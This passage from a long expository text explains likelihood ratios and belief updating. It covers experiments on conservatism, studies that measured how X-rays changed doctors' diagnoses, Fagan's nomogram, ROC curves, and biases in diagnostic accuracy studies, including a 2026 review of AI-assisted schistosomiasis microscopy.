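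The products of the estimated ratios were sometimes too extreme, and in one case favoured the wrong bag. The editors tended to overrate the evidence for beginnings, and multiplying the ratios magnified this error. In the first round of estimates, one editor in effect gave a ratio of 3.7 to a pair that was equally common in both positions. Over ten letter pairs, that error would multiply the odds by more than 400,000. After Phillips removed this bias, the products fell between the correct odds and the odds the editors had stated. The editors had therefore both misjudged individual letter pairs and combined the evidence badly.

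This is good evidence that people lose information when they combine items, but weaker evidence that PIP would give accurate odds. Phillips could remove the bias only because he knew the correct ratios, which would not be available in a military PIP.

### Reluctance to move far from the starting odds

Du Charme doubted that either explanation was enough. Several experimenters had found that people respond almost correctly to the first item in a sequence, which misperception does not explain. Du Charme suggested a *response bias*, in which people may process the evidence well but avoid stating extreme numbers.

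In the test of this idea, 26 students saw the heights of people drawn from either the male or the female population, and gave the odds that the group was male or female. Their answers were nearly perfect as long as the correct odds were no more extreme than 10 to 1 in either direction. Beyond that, their answers were much less extreme than the correct odds. In one sequence the correct odds after four heights were about 65,000 to 1, and the median answer was 39 to 1. A single extreme height that justified odds of about 7,700 to 1 produced a median answer of 40 to 1. Misaggregation cannot explain that shortfall, because the prior odds were even and there was nothing to combine with the single height.

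But large numbers were only part of the problem. When Du Charme told students that the prior odds were 100 to 1, they revised the odds well until they reached nearly 1,000 to 1. They seemed reluctant to move the odds more than about a factor of ten from the starting value. The same pattern appeared with the lengths of imaginary species of fish. This pattern fits the poker chip results less well, because most students in the 1965 experiments undervalued the evidence by a roughly constant proportion, even near even odds.

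Du Charme's results weaken the original case for PIP, since they suggest that people can combine evidence over a limited range. They also give a different reason to use PIP, which is that its operators seldom have to state a number large enough to trigger the bias, because the likelihood ratio of a single item is usually modest.

### Recent research on conservatism

Economists who have since studied the question no longer treat conservatism as a general rule. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2025), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, propose that people know which way to revise their beliefs but are unsure how far. This would lead them to revise too much when the evidence is weak and too little when it is strong, as Phillips and Edwards's participants did with the 55/45 and 85/15 bags respectively. Augenblick and colleagues found this pattern in abstract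 experiments, a more naturalistic experiment, sports betting and financial markets. The market data make it hard to attribute the pattern to the use of students and poker chips in experiments.

Ba, Bohren and Imas (2024), in *Over- and Underreaction to Information*, attribute both errors to limits on attention and mental processing. In their model, people simplify the situation and then process the information imprecisely, so they overreact when the environment is complex or the signals are noisy.

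The error also depends on the question people are asked. Fan, Liang and Peng (2024), in *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, gave people the same information and asked them either to infer the underlying state or to forecast an outcome. With poker chips, the first task would be judging which bag the chips come from, and the second would be predicting later draws. Participants underreacted when they inferred the state, as in Edwards's experiments, but overreacted when they made forecasts.

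## Measuring how much an X-ray changed a doctor's diagnosis

In the early 1970s Edwards began to study inferred likelihood ratios in doctors treating real patients. At the University of Michigan he worked with the radiologist John Thornbury and the psychologist Dennis Fryback. They asked doctors how probable a diagnosis was before and after an X-ray examination, and used the change in the odds to measure how much the doctors had learned from it. They published the study in *Radiology* in 1975.

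The examination was the excretory urogram, a set of X-ray films of the urinary tract. The patient receives an injection of contrast medium, a liquid that blocks X-rays. Within 15 to 20 minutes the kidneys excrete it into the urinary tract, which then shows up on the films (Wagner and Krieger, *Four Common X-Ray Procedures*, 1982). Doctors used the urogram mainly to look for obstructions such as tumours and calcifications, but also for disease of the kidneys' blood vessels, which occasionally causes high blood pressure.

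American doctors ordered nearly four million urograms in 1970, and they had good reason to ask which ones were worth doing. The examination was uncomfortable and exposed the patient to a fairly high dose of radiation. In a series of almost 33,000 patients, 1.7% had an acute reaction to the contrast medium. About one in twenty of these reactions was severe or life-threatening, and one patient died.

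The usual way to judge an X-ray's usefulness was to count abnormal results, a measure called diagnostic yield. Among 164 women with repeated urinary infections, for example, 5.5% of urograms were abnormal, and only one showed anything that might have mattered. But diagnostic yield doesn't count normal results, which can rule out a disease or spare the patient an operation. A measure based on how much the doctor's opinion changed includes both normal and abnormal results.

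### How the study worked

The study followed 67 patients referred to two outpatient clinics for a urogram. The referring doctor estimated the probability of the most likely diagnosis before the examination and again after receiving the result. Thornbury, Fryback and Edwards converted both estimates to odds and divided the second by the first to get the inferred likelihood ratio, as Edwards had done with the poker chips.

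Suppose a doctor thinks there is a 50% chance that a patient's pain comes from a kidney stone, and raises this to 84% after seeing the urogram. The odds go from 1 to 5.25, so the inferred ratio is 5.25. Another doctor is already 95% sure of a stone and becomes 99% sure. The odds go from 19 to 99, and the inferred ratio is 5.2.

The urogram raised the first doctor's estimate by 34 percentage points and the second's by only 4, but evidence of the same strength would produce both changes. The second doctor's remaining doubt fell from one chance in 20 to one in 100, which takes substantial evidence. If the investigators had used percentage points, their measure would have depended heavily on how sure each doctor already was.

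The investigators then took the logarithm of the ratio to measure the size of the change. A doctor who goes from 50% to 84% has a base-10 log ratio of 0.72, and one who goes from 50% to 16% has −0.72. Averaging the two would give zero, as if neither doctor had learned anything. The absolute value is 0.72 for both, and it stays the same whether a doctor states the probability that the patient has a stone or the probability that the patient does not.

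| Before | After | Change in percentage points | Inferred ratio | Index (base 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | +10 | 1.5 | 0.18 |
| 50% | 84% | +34 | 5.25 | 0.72 |
| 50% | 16% | −34 | 0.19 | 0.72 |
| 95% | 99% | +4 | 5.2 | 0.72 |
| 95% | 99.9% | +4.9 | 53 | 1.72 |
| 95% | 100% | +5 | infinite | infinite |

The bottom two rows show a weakness of the index. A probability of 100% corresponds to odds of 1 divided by 0, so a doctor who goes from 95% to 100% has an infinite inferred ratio. One such answer would make the study's average infinite. A doctor who starts at 100% is also a problem, because no finite likelihood ratio could change that probability. Answers of 0% cause the same trouble. Even without answers of 0% or 100%, the index is very sensitive to small differences near the ends of the scale. The doctors who finish at 99% and 99.9% might describe their confidence in the same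 words, but one inferred ratio is ten times the other.

The index also covers only one diagnosis. A doctor might put the chance of a stone at 60%, a tumour at 30% and something else at 10%. If the urogram makes a tumour very unlikely but leaves the chance of a stone at 60%, the index is zero, although the doctor has learned something important.

### What the urograms did

For 35 of the 67 patients, or 52%, the index was below 0.5. Wagner and Krieger describe this as little or no change in the doctors' estimates, but they do not give the base of the logarithm. In base 10, an index of 0.5 is a ratio of 3.2, enough to move a doctor's estimate from 50% to 76%. Boyle (1983), in *Comparative Clinical Efficacy of Computed Tomography, Ultrasonography, and Nuclear Medicine*, gives natural logarithms as the method in such studies. With natural logarithms, 0.5 is a ratio of only 1.6, which moves an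 estimate from 50% to 62%. If the index was in base 10, some of the 35 urograms may have influenced the doctors a fair amount.

About half of the patients for whom the doctor's estimate did not change turned out to have essential hypertension, high blood pressure not caused by another disease. Wagner and Krieger infer that these patients' doctors had ordered the urogram to check for disease of the kidneys' blood vessels, which causes about 10% of cases of high blood pressure. Most such patients will have a normal urogram.

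A normal urogram should still have changed the doctors' estimates. In a large study of high blood pressure, the urogram was abnormal in 78.2% of patients with serious disease of one kidney's blood vessels and in 11.4% of patients with essential hypertension. A normal urogram therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.218/0.886, or about 0.25. It lowers a 10% chance of the disease to 2.7%, which is an index of 0.61 in base 10 and 1.4 with natural logarithms. Doctors who reported no change may have been as conservative as the students in Edwards's laboratory, or their urograms may have been less accurate than those in the large study. In either case, an index of zero does not show that the film contained no information.

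Wagner and Krieger also argue that a test to rule out a rare disease may be worthwhile even though it usually comes back normal, if missing the disease could be fatal. They expect the probabilities before and after such a test to be similar, so the index would be close to zero. They are right that a low index does not prove a test wasteful, but similar probabilities do not always produce a low index. A fall from 2% to 0.2% is less than two percentage points, yet it divides the odds by about ten and gives an index of about 1 in base 10. The index would be zero only if the doctor wrote down the same probability before and after the test, perhaps because 1% already seemed the lowest sensible estimate.

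Wagner and Krieger mainly criticized the study for mixing patients with very different complaints. A doctor deciding whether to order a urogram needs to know how much it reveals about patients with a particular problem, such as blood in the urine. They called studies without results for separate groups "virtually meaningless" as a guide to practice. This seems too harsh, since the study showed that the measurement was feasible. But a doctor could not tell from an average over 67 varied patients which of them should have had the examination.

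### The American College of Radiology study

The Michigan team had developed the method for a much larger project, the American College of Radiology's study of the value of X-rays. According to *Efficacy of diagnostic X-ray examination* (1978), a letter to the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, the College had been working on the study since 1971. Thornbury, Edwards and Fryback tried out two ideas for it between 1971 and 1973: using doctors' probabilities to measure the effect of a test, and dividing efficacy, the benefit of a test, into a hierarchy of levels. The College called the effect on the doctor's diagnostic thinking "efficacy 1" and studied it first.

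The letter was a response to a 1977 study by Harvey Fineberg and colleagues, who had used both ideas to assess computed tomography (CT) of the head. CT, which combines X-rays from many angles into an image of a slice of the body, was then new and expensive. Fineberg's team also asked each doctor who requested a scan which other tests he or she would definitely or probably have required if no CT scanner had been available.

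Answers to such questions can be a poor guide to what happens. Boyle describes another team that used doctors' changed plans to predict how far CT would reduce the use of other tests, and later found that the reduction had not happened. The team blamed a shortage of scanner time and poor scheduling. Boyle adds that doctors may not carry out their plans, and may have ordered other tests after the scan anyway.

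The College collected its data between 1974 and 1977 at sites that included emergency rooms. Loop and Lusted (1978) reported the results in *American College of Radiology Diagnostic Efficacy Studies*, and Boyle later examined them closely. Only 34% of the urograms in the emergency rooms had an index below 0.75. In the 1975 study, at least 52% were below 0.75, because that many were below 0.5. If the two studies used the same base, urograms changed doctors' opinions much more often in the College's study. Wagner and Krieger suggest that the designs or the patients may have differed. Emergency patients plausibly included fewer people being routinely checked for a cause of high blood pressure and more with sudden pain, for whom a urogram can settle the diagnosis.

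The study also tested whether doctors could give the answers the method needs. The investigators trained them extensively to express their opinions as odds, but when the doctors could choose between odds and percentages, only 20% to 30% chose odds. The investigators could not use 9% of the questionnaires, in some cases because the doctor had apparently struggled with the idea of stating a probability.

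Boyle took the doctors' preference as a sign that they do not think in odds. That is a reason not to ask doctors for odds, but investigators can still convert percentages to odds for their calculations. Bell, a critic whom Boyle quotes, worried more about how doctors would receive the results. Bell wrote that talk of the variance of absolute log likelihood ratios "tends to turn off clinicians' ears". A study meant to change medical practice has to be understandable to doctors, and an average index of 0.6 is hard to relate to a patient.

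### Extreme and rounded answers

In more than 13% of cases in the College's study, the doctor's initial probability was above 98% or below 2%. Several doctors also gave probabilities of 0 or 1 despite strict instructions not to. Loop and Lusted replied that such answers are rarely sensible, and that doctors who give them nearly always mean a very small or very large probability.

They are probably right about what the doctors meant, but the investigators still have to choose a number to replace the 1. If a doctor starts at 95%, replacing a final answer of 100% with 99% gives an inferred ratio of 5.2, and replacing it with 99.9% gives 53. The difference comes from the investigators' choice, not from anything the doctor said. Boyle doubted that 95%, 98% and 100% meant different things to doctors, and pointed out that nobody had shown they did. Even a change from 95% to 98% gives a ratio of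 2.6.

Doctors also gave round values, such as 1%, 5%, 10% and 20%, in 98.8% of their answers. Loop and Lusted saw no reason why this "rough-and-ready simplification" should not be good enough in practice. This is reasonable for most clinical decisions, because a doctor rarely needs to distinguish 20% from 22%.

Rounding causes more trouble for the index, because the round values are unevenly spaced on the scale of odds. Going from 50% to 60% multiplies the odds by 1.5, from 10% to 20% by 2.25, and from 1% to 5% by 5.2. Moving up one round value therefore gives a small index in the middle of the scale and a large one near the ends. A doctor whose opinion changes only slightly may also give the same round value twice, which makes the index zero.

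Albert (1978), in *Decision Theory in Medicine*, called the accuracy of probability estimates a "major stumbling block" for both medical and other decisions. In gambling experiments, people overestimate low probabilities and underestimate high ones, and what they stand to win or lose can influence their estimates. But Albert also cited research suggesting that experienced clinicians may make few errors overall, and described sensitivity analysis, which means repeating a calculation with the highest and lowest plausible probabilities to see whether the conclusion changes.

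Sensitivity analysis shows how imprecise a single inferred ratio can be. If a doctor's probability for a diagnosis rises from 50% to 90% after seeing the X-ray, the inferred ratio is 9. But if the first answer could equally have been anywhere from 40% to 60%, and the second anywhere from 85% to 95%, the ratio could be as low as 3.8 or as high as 28.5. Averaging over many patients reduces this uncertainty if the errors are random, but not if most doctors err in the same direction.

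Doctors in the College's study did err in the same direction in at least one group of cases. They put the probability of a fracture at 50% for 197 patients with injured limbs, but fewer than 71 of these patients, or under 36%, had one. Some doctors may have used 50% to mean that they did not know.

An inaccurate prior distorts the inferred ratio even if the doctor's final opinion is correct. Suppose the chance of a fracture before the X-ray is 36%, but the doctor estimates 50%. If the film shows a fracture and the doctor correctly raises the estimate to 95%, the inferred ratio is 19, but moving from 36% to 95% requires a ratio of about 34. If the film looks normal and the doctor correctly lowers the estimate to 5%, the odds appear to fall by a factor of 19, but the true factor is about 11. The method would understate the evidence from films that show fractures and overstate the evidence from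 normal ones.

### A change of opinion can be a mistake

Even if doctors reported their opinions perfectly, the index would not show whether the opinions had improved. Suppose two doctors each think there is a 50% chance of a kidney stone, and both lower their estimate to 16% after a normal urogram. One patient has no stone, but the other has a stone that was not visible on the film. The index is 0.72 for both doctors, although the second doctor's estimate became less accurate.

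Turing's expected weight of evidence would distinguish the two patients, because a misleading film has a negative weight and lowers the average. The index uses the absolute value, which removes this distinction. If doctors trusted a film that was no better than a coin toss, it might move their probability of the diagnosis from 50% to 84% half the time and to 16% the other half. The average index would be 0.72, although the average weight in favour of the truth would be zero.

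Doctors sometimes revise a probability more than a test result justifies. Albert imagines a patient with a 50% chance of active tuberculosis who has a positive tuberculin skin test. In this example, the test is positive in 95% of people with active tuberculosis and 80% of people without it, so the likelihood ratio is only 1.2 and the probability should rise to 54%. A doctor who thought the test reliable and raised the probability to 90% would have an inferred ratio of 9. The inferred ratio would therefore make the test appear more useful the more the doctor overestimated it.

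In *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, a 2021 study of hypothetical cases, practitioners' estimates implied a median likelihood ratio of 21 for a positive exercise stress test, which checks for poor blood supply to the heart. Published evidence put the true ratio between 2.0 and 2.7.

Wagner and Krieger therefore asked why anyone would use doctors' opinions when investigators can calculate a likelihood ratio from sensitivity and specificity. The first of two good answers is that a doctor may learn nothing new from an accurate test. If an earlier test has already shown the stone, a urogram that shows it again adds little, however high its likelihood ratio in a published study. Under the chain rule for dependent evidence, the inferred ratio is the doctor's own estimate of what the new finding adds to the earlier ones. Investigators usually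 calculate the published ratio without considering earlier findings.

The other answer is that a test can help only by influencing the doctor who reads the result. Boyle argues that doctors usually cannot find out whether a particular result is correct until much later, so its correctness cannot affect what they think at the time. They are influenced by the result and by what they already know about the test's accuracy. A study of doctors' opinions will therefore reveal whether they are ignoring an accurate test, which a study of sensitivity and specificity cannot do.

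Both answers support measuring changes of opinion in addition to accuracy, but not in place of it, because a large index is desirable only if there is separate evidence that the test is accurate.

### What would have happened without the test

A comparison of opinions before and after a test also assumes that the test caused the change. Wagner and Krieger raise two difficulties. A doctor who has ordered an uncomfortable and somewhat risky examination has a motive to find the result helpful, which could inflate the second estimate. The doctor would also have learned more without the urogram, as symptoms developed and other results arrived. The fair comparison is therefore between what the doctor learns from the urogram now and what he or she would have learned a little later without it. How much the difference matters depends on whether the delay would harm the patient.

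Another bias makes the index too low. In a study of radioisotope scans at the Peter Bent Brigham Hospital in Boston, doctors stayed close to their initial estimates even when the scans gave strong evidence against them. Psychologists call this *anchoring*. Asking doctors to write down a probability before the test could make it worse by giving them a figure to hold on to. The wish to justify the test makes the index too high, but there is no reason to expect the two biases to cancel out.

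Boyle's own study dealt with part of the problem by comparing tests with one another. It randomly assigned 231 patients with suspected liver masses or disorders of the pancreas at the Royal Victoria Hospital in Montreal to CT, ultrasound or a nuclear medicine scan. Any general tendency among doctors to overstate or understate changes of opinion should then affect the groups about equally, although doctors could still have been more enthusiastic about one technology than another.

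Boyle also asked doctors to choose a range of probabilities instead of giving an exact figure. This suited their habit of rounding and avoided answers of 0% and 100%, but it could not detect a change within a range.

For the pancreas, CT changed doctors' diagnoses more than ultrasound did, but Boyle found no difference in how the doctors then managed their patients. For the liver, CT changed diagnoses no more than ultrasound or nuclear medicine did, and nuclear medicine did best on the measures of management. So the test that changes diagnoses most does not always affect management most. Bell had made the same point, writing that doctors will regard a test that does not alter treatment as useless "even if it provides a carload of information".

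### From a single index to six levels

Fryback and Thornbury (1991), in *The efficacy of diagnostic imaging*, gave the change in a doctor's opinion a place in a larger scheme. They divided the benefits of an imaging test into six levels:

| Level | What a study at this level examines |
|---|---|
| 1 | The technical quality of the images |
| 2 | The accuracy of the diagnoses made from them, including sensitivity and specificity |
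| 3 | Whether the information changes the referring doctor's diagnostic thinking |
| 4 | Whether it changes the plan for managing the patient |
| 5 | Whether patients do better as a result |
| 6 | The costs and benefits to society |

The inferred likelihood ratio measures level 3. Fryback and Thornbury argue that success at each level is needed for success at the levels above but does not guarantee it. For example, a sharp image may not lead to a correct diagnosis, and a correct diagnosis may not change the treatment if no good treatment exists.

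The hierarchy places accuracy below diagnostic thinking, so a change of opinion counts in a test's favour only once other studies have shown that the test is accurate. This answers much of the objection about misleading films. The claim that each level is necessary for the next is less convincing. A normal X-ray may greatly relieve a patient even if the doctor never suspected anything serious. If peace of mind counts as a benefit, this is a gain at level 5 without any change at levels 3 or 4.

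Researchers still compare doctors' opinions before and after a test. Between 2012 and 2014, one team did this with 245 emergency doctors and CT scans of 1,280 patients who had abdominal pain, chest pain, breathlessness or headache. As Diagnostic Imaging reported in *ED physicians feel better about diagnosis when CT involved*, the doctors became more certain of their diagnoses (level 3) and changed some decisions about whether to admit patients (level 4). Their greater certainty was not in itself evidence that the diagnoses were right.

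Other researchers use the levels to decide what to look for. *ICU patients with infectious complications after abdominopelvic surgery* examined whether intensive care patients who needed an abdominal CT scan should also have a chest scan. Three radiologists reviewed 143 scans and noted any abnormality that an abdominal scan alone would have missed. An intensive care doctor then searched hospital records to see whether these findings had changed the patients' care.

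The model has also become a standard way to sort the evidence for radiology software. *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, a review of 173 commercial products, uses an adapted version in which level 3 covers changes in the radiologist's judgement and how well radiologists perform with and without the software. This is broader than the measure used by Thornbury, Fryback and Edwards, who recorded how far the test moved the opinion of the doctor who ordered it. A study of performance also measures whether the radiologist's answers became more accurate. The *Radiology AI Deployment and Assessment Rubric (RADAR)* adds a seventh level, for whether a system is worth using in a particular hospital, because results from one institution may not hold in another.

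## Calculating likelihood ratios from patients with known diagnoses

The ratios in the urogram study came from doctors' opinions. Investigators can instead calculate a likelihood ratio by giving a test to patients whose diagnosis they establish in some other way, such as a biopsy, and counting the results.

In *Statistical Problems in Assessing Methods of Medical Diagnosis*, Yerushalmy (1947) compared four kinds of chest X-ray for detecting tuberculosis. Yerushalmy defined sensitivity and specificity but described determining both as "the usual procedure", so was probably not the first to use them. The paper does not combine them into a likelihood ratio.

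In 1959 Robert Ledley and Lee Lusted proposed treating diagnosis as a problem in conditional probability. Other researchers then used a computer to apply Bayes' theorem to congenital heart disease, and by the mid-1970s several more groups had adopted the theorem. According to Adams's *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors*, the main obstacle was a lack of data for estimating the probabilities.

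In the British teaching film *The Logical Analysis of Clinical Medicine, Part One*, Card (1975) worked through the case of a 45-year-old man with diarrhoea, painless jaundice and severe itching. As Card added the findings one at a time, cancer became more probable. Card then added that the man was taking the sedative Librium. By the end, the probability of drug-induced jaundice, the correct diagnosis, was 98.5%.

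Every such calculation uses likelihood ratios, even if nobody writes them down. Turing had used them explicitly in his wartime example about heart failure, though with invented figures. Medical researchers began to report the ratio itself in the 1970s, but neither the urogram study nor any other paper from that decade can simply be credited with introducing it to medicine.

The *New England Journal of Medicine* of 31 July 1975 contained a letter by T. J. Fagan, with a chart for applying likelihood ratios, and an article by Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer on weighing the benefits of a treatment against its harms. Their method, much like Rohde's formula, gives a probability of disease above which doctors should treat. In 1976 Barbara McNeil and James Adelstein of Harvard Medical School defined the likelihood ratio of a test as sensitivity divided by the false positive rate, which is LR+.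 Van der Helm and Hische (1979), in *Application of Bayes's theorem to results of quantitative clinical chemical determinations*, assigned a separate likelihood ratio to each result of a laboratory measurement and proposed that laboratories print these ratios in their reports.

### Fagan's nomogram

The chart in Fagan (1975), *Nomogram for Bayes's theorem*, lets doctors use a likelihood ratio without converting probabilities to odds. It has three vertical scales, with the pre-test probability on the left, the likelihood ratio in the middle and the post-test probability on the right. The doctor lays a ruler across the first two values and reads the answer where the ruler crosses the right-hand scale.

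The chart works because the logarithms of odds and likelihood ratios add. On the left, each probability sits at a height equal to minus the logarithm of its odds, so the smallest probabilities are at the top. On the right, the height is the logarithm of the odds, and the smallest probabilities are at the bottom. A ruler crosses the middle scale halfway between the other two, so its height there is the average of the heights at the two ends:

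(log posterior odds − log prior odds) / 2 = (log likelihood ratio) / 2

If the middle scale marks each likelihood ratio at half its logarithm, the ruler always gives the answer that Bayes' theorem requires.

Reading the chart by eye is only slightly less accurate than calculating the probabilities. In an example from MSD Manuals' *Fagan Nomogram*, 30% of a group of women have a urinary tract infection, and the test has an LR+ of 4.73 and an LR− of 0.34. Using the ruler, the reader finds that the probability of infection is slightly less than 70% after a positive result and slightly more than 10% after a negative one. The calculated figures are 67% and 13%.

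### Results with more than two levels

Many tests produce a number, which a laboratory then labels positive or negative. For example, a blood test measures ferritin, a protein that stores iron. A low level suggests that a patient's anaemia comes from a lack of iron. Unbound Medicine's *Odds-Likelihood Ratios* gives a separate likelihood ratio for each range of results, using data that Guyatt and colleagues published in 1992. The last column applies each ratio to a patient whose probability of iron deficiency is 30% before the test.

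| Ferritin (micrograms per litre) | Likelihood ratio | Probability, from 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 or more | 0.08 | 3% |
| 45–99 | 0.54 | 19% |
| 35–44 | 1.83 | 44% |
| 25–34 | 2.54 | 52% |
| 15–24 | 8.83 | 79% |
| 15 or less | 51.85 | 96% |

A prior probability of 30% corresponds to odds of 0.43. If the patient's ferritin is 20, the odds become 0.43 × 8.83, or 3.8, and the probability is 79%. If the ferritin is 60, the odds become 0.43 × 0.54, or 0.23, and the probability is 19%.

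If the laboratory reported only whether ferritin was below 45, a patient at 40 and a patient at 10 would both have a "low" result, and their doctors would give them the same probability of iron deficiency. With the full table, the probabilities are 44% and 96%. The ratio for a "low" result is an average of the ratios for the four ranges below 45, weighted by the share of people without iron deficiency in each range. This average is too high for the patient at 40 and too low for the patient at 10.

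Using a single cut-off can discard much of the information in a test result. Researchers gave 2,620 men aged 40 or older a blood test for prostate-specific antigen (PSA) and used biopsies to find out who had prostate cancer. With the standard cut-off of 4 micrograms per litre, a positive result had a likelihood ratio of only 1.3, which makes the test look almost useless. But the ratio was 1.0 for results between 4 and 10, 1.5 between 10 and 20, and 6.3 above 20. About two thirds of the men who tested positive had a result between 4 and 10, which does not change the probability of cancer. For a man with a prior of 30%, a result above 20 raises that probability to 73%.

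### Likelihood ratios on an ROC curve

Lowering a test's cut-off catches more people with the disease but also produces more false positives. A *receiver operating characteristic* (ROC) curve shows this trade-off. Each point on the curve stands for one cut-off, with the false positive rate (1 − specificity) on the horizontal axis and the sensitivity on the vertical axis. The strictest cut-offs are near the bottom left corner, and the most lenient are near the top right.

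Engineers developed ROC curves to evaluate radar, and psychologists then used them to study perception. Metz, Starr and Lusted applied them to medical images in *Quantitative Evaluation of Visual Detection Performance in Medicine* (1976). For these images, the cut-off is the confidence a radiologist needs before reporting an abnormality. Without the curve, investigators might conclude that one scanner is more sensitive than another when the radiologist only needed less confidence to call its images abnormal.

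Every likelihood ratio of the test is the slope of a line on this graph. Habibzadeh and Habibzadeh illustrate this with fasting blood sugar as a test for diabetes. They assume that blood sugar is normally distributed in each group, with a mean of 99.7 mg/dL (standard deviation 7.2) in people with diabetes and 89.7 mg/dL (standard deviation 5.0) in healthy people.

| Result | Line on the graph | Slope, or likelihood ratio |
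|---|---|---|
| 98 or more | from the origin to the point for 98 | 12 |
| Less than 98 | from the point for 98 to the top right corner | 0.42 |
| Between 93 and 98 | from the point for 98 to the point for 93 | 1.2 |
| Exactly 98 | tangent to the curve at the point for 98 | 2.7 |

The line from the origin rises by the sensitivity and runs across by the false positive rate, so its slope is LR+. Lowering the cut-off from 98 by a small amount *h* increases the sensitivity by the share of people with diabetes whose blood sugar is between 98 − *h* and 98, and increases the false positive rate by the share of healthy people in the same range. The slope of the line between the points for the two cut-offs is the first share divided by the second, which is the likelihood ratio for that range. As *h* shrinks towards zero, the range closes in on 98 and the line becomes the tangent, so the tangent's slope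 is the likelihood ratio for a result of exactly 98.

Confusing the two slopes can cause a large error. If 10% of patients have diabetes, a doctor who uses the LR+ of 12 for a patient at exactly 98 will put the probability at 57%. The correct ratio of 2.7 gives 23%. For a patient at 105, the same normal distributions give a ratio of about 57, which makes the probability 86%. The LR+ of 12 averages over both patients and everyone else above the cut-off. Habibzadeh and Habibzadeh list five papers, including Kallner's tutorial, that wrongly equate LR+ with the slope of the curve at the cut-off.

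Van der Helm and Hische were therefore right that cut-offs lead doctors to the wrong probabilities. But investigators rarely have enough patients to know the slope of the curve at one point, so an exact ratio is hard to obtain. Ranges such as those for ferritin are a compromise between a cut-off and an exact ratio.

### An accuracy review from 2026

Researchers now usually pool several accuracy studies to estimate a ratio. Desale, Alemu and Hailu (2026), in *Accuracy of AI-assisted diagnostic tools for Schistosoma haematobium*, did this for microscopes with software that looks for parasitic worm eggs in urine. The worm causes urogenital schistosomiasis, a common disease in sub-Saharan Africa. From ten studies they estimated a sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 89%, with an LR+ of 7.6 and an LR− of 0.14. Using Fagan's nomogram, they showed that if 20% of people have the infection, the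 probability of infection is 66% after a positive result and 3% after a negative one.

They write that a positive test "makes infection 7–8 times more likely", but in their example it raises the probability of infection from 20% to 66%, a factor of 3.3. The odds rise by a factor of 7.6, from 0.25 to 1.9. It would be correct to say that a positive result is 7.6 times as probable in a person with the infection as in a person without it.

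### Mild and severe disease

The likelihood ratios in the stool test example stayed the same when 2,000 more people without cancer were added, but only because the new people tested positive as often as the people without cancer who were already there. In practice, when a disease becomes more or less common, the kinds of patient being tested often change too.

Bowel cancer is a *composite hypothesis*, one that consists of several more specific hypotheses, such as early cancer and advanced cancer. Its likelihood is a weighted average of theirs. Suppose the stool test detects 43% of early cancers and 90% of advanced ones, and the specificity is always 91%:

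| Advanced cancers, as a share of all cancers | Sensitivity | LR+ | LR− |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 52% | 5.8 | 0.52 |
| 50% | 67% | 7.4 | 0.37 |
| 80% | 81% | 9.0 | 0.21 |

A hospital that sees mostly advanced cancers would publish better likelihood ratios than a screening programme could achieve with the same test. "No cancer" is also a composite hypothesis, since it includes people with other conditions. A clinic for people with bowel symptoms sees many patients with haemorrhoids, which can also cause a positive test, so the test's specificity will tend to be lower there than in the general population.

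Averages can also hide differences between tests. Metz and colleagues imagine two scanners for liver cancer, one better at finding scattered tumours and the other at finding single ones. A study that mixed the two kinds of patient might find the scanners equally good. That result would be correct for that mixture but would mislead a doctor whose patients nearly all had one kind of tumour.

Desale and colleagues measured how much a test's performance varied between places. Sensitivity was almost the same where the infection was common (88%) and where it was less common (87%), but specificity was 83% in the first setting and 93% in the second. The LR+ was therefore about 5 in the first setting and about 12 in the second. For a person with a prior of 20%, a positive result would raise the probability of infection to 56% using the first ratio and 76% using the second.

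The setting may not be the whole cause, because the devices differed too. Six of the eight datasets from the more heavily infected areas came from versions of one microscope, the SchistoScope, and five of the seven from the other areas came from newer detection software. Across all devices, the SchistoScope had the lower specificity.

Even so, a doctor does better to carry over a likelihood ratio from one setting to the other than a post-test probability. The ratio differed between the two settings by a factor of about 2.4, but the prior odds of disease differ by a factor of nearly 17 between a patient with a 1.5% prior probability and one with a 20% prior probability.

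### Errors in the reference standard

An accuracy study needs a *reference standard*, the method used to determine who has the disease. Yerushalmy called the problem of choosing one "a vicious circle", because investigators can identify people with the disease only by using one of the tests they want to compare. If they declare one test correct, they will count every disagreement with it as an error in the other tests, even when another test is better.

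In Yerushalmy's data, five experts read films of about 1,200 people. On the large celluloid film, the usual standard, one expert found 50 people with signs of tuberculosis and another found 100. A third found 59, then missed between 24% and 30% of them on the other three kinds of film, which made those films look clearly inferior. But when this expert read the celluloid films twice, they missed 22% of the people on the first reading whom they identified on the second, so most of the apparent inferiority came from the reader.

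Yerushalmy solved this problem by using all 20 readings of each person, from five experts and four kinds of film, and counting someone as positive if at least 11 readings were positive. This gave 62 positive people, and so 310 chances for each kind of film to produce a correct positive reading. The celluloid film, the supposed standard, produced 250, and each of the others produced 259.

All ten studies in the schistosomiasis review compared the software with a person looking for eggs under a microscope, who can miss light infections. If the software finds an egg that the person missed, the study records a false positive. This could by itself make specificity appear lower where infection is common. Suppose the software really has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, so that its true LR+ is 18. Suppose also that the person misses 20% of infections, never reports one that is absent,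 and misses different infections from the software only by chance. Here are the results for 2,000 people in each of two places:

| | 15% infected | 50% infected |
|---|---|---|
| People the microscopist calls uninfected | 1,760 | 1,200 |
| Infected people among them whom the software detects | 54 | 180 |
| Uninfected people whom the software calls positive | 85 | 50 |
| Apparent specificity | 92% | 81% |
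| Apparent LR+ | 11.4 | 4.7 |

These figures are close to those Desale and colleagues found, even though the software in this example performs identically in both places. The example does not prove that missed infections caused the difference they measured, but it shows that the software may have performed just as well where infection was common.

Errors in the standard can also make a test look better than it is. Desale and colleagues suggest that the software's true sensitivity might be higher than their estimate, but it could also be lower. The person and the software both look for eggs in urine, so both are likely to miss an infection that produces very few eggs. The study would then count the software's miss as a correct negative, which would make the sensitivity estimate too high.

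### Patients who never have the definitive test

Doctors are more likely to order a definitive test, such as a biopsy or an endoscopy, for a patient whose first test was positive. The likelihood ratios from a study that includes only patients who had the definitive test can therefore be badly wrong, an error known as *verification bias*.

Suppose that in the stool test example all 200 people with a positive result have an endoscopy, but only one in ten of the 1,830 with a negative result does. The endoscopies find all 20 cancers among the positives and, on average, one of the 10 cancers among the negatives.

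| | Bowel cancer | No bowel cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Positive test | 20 | 180 |
| Negative test, with endoscopy | 1 | 182 |

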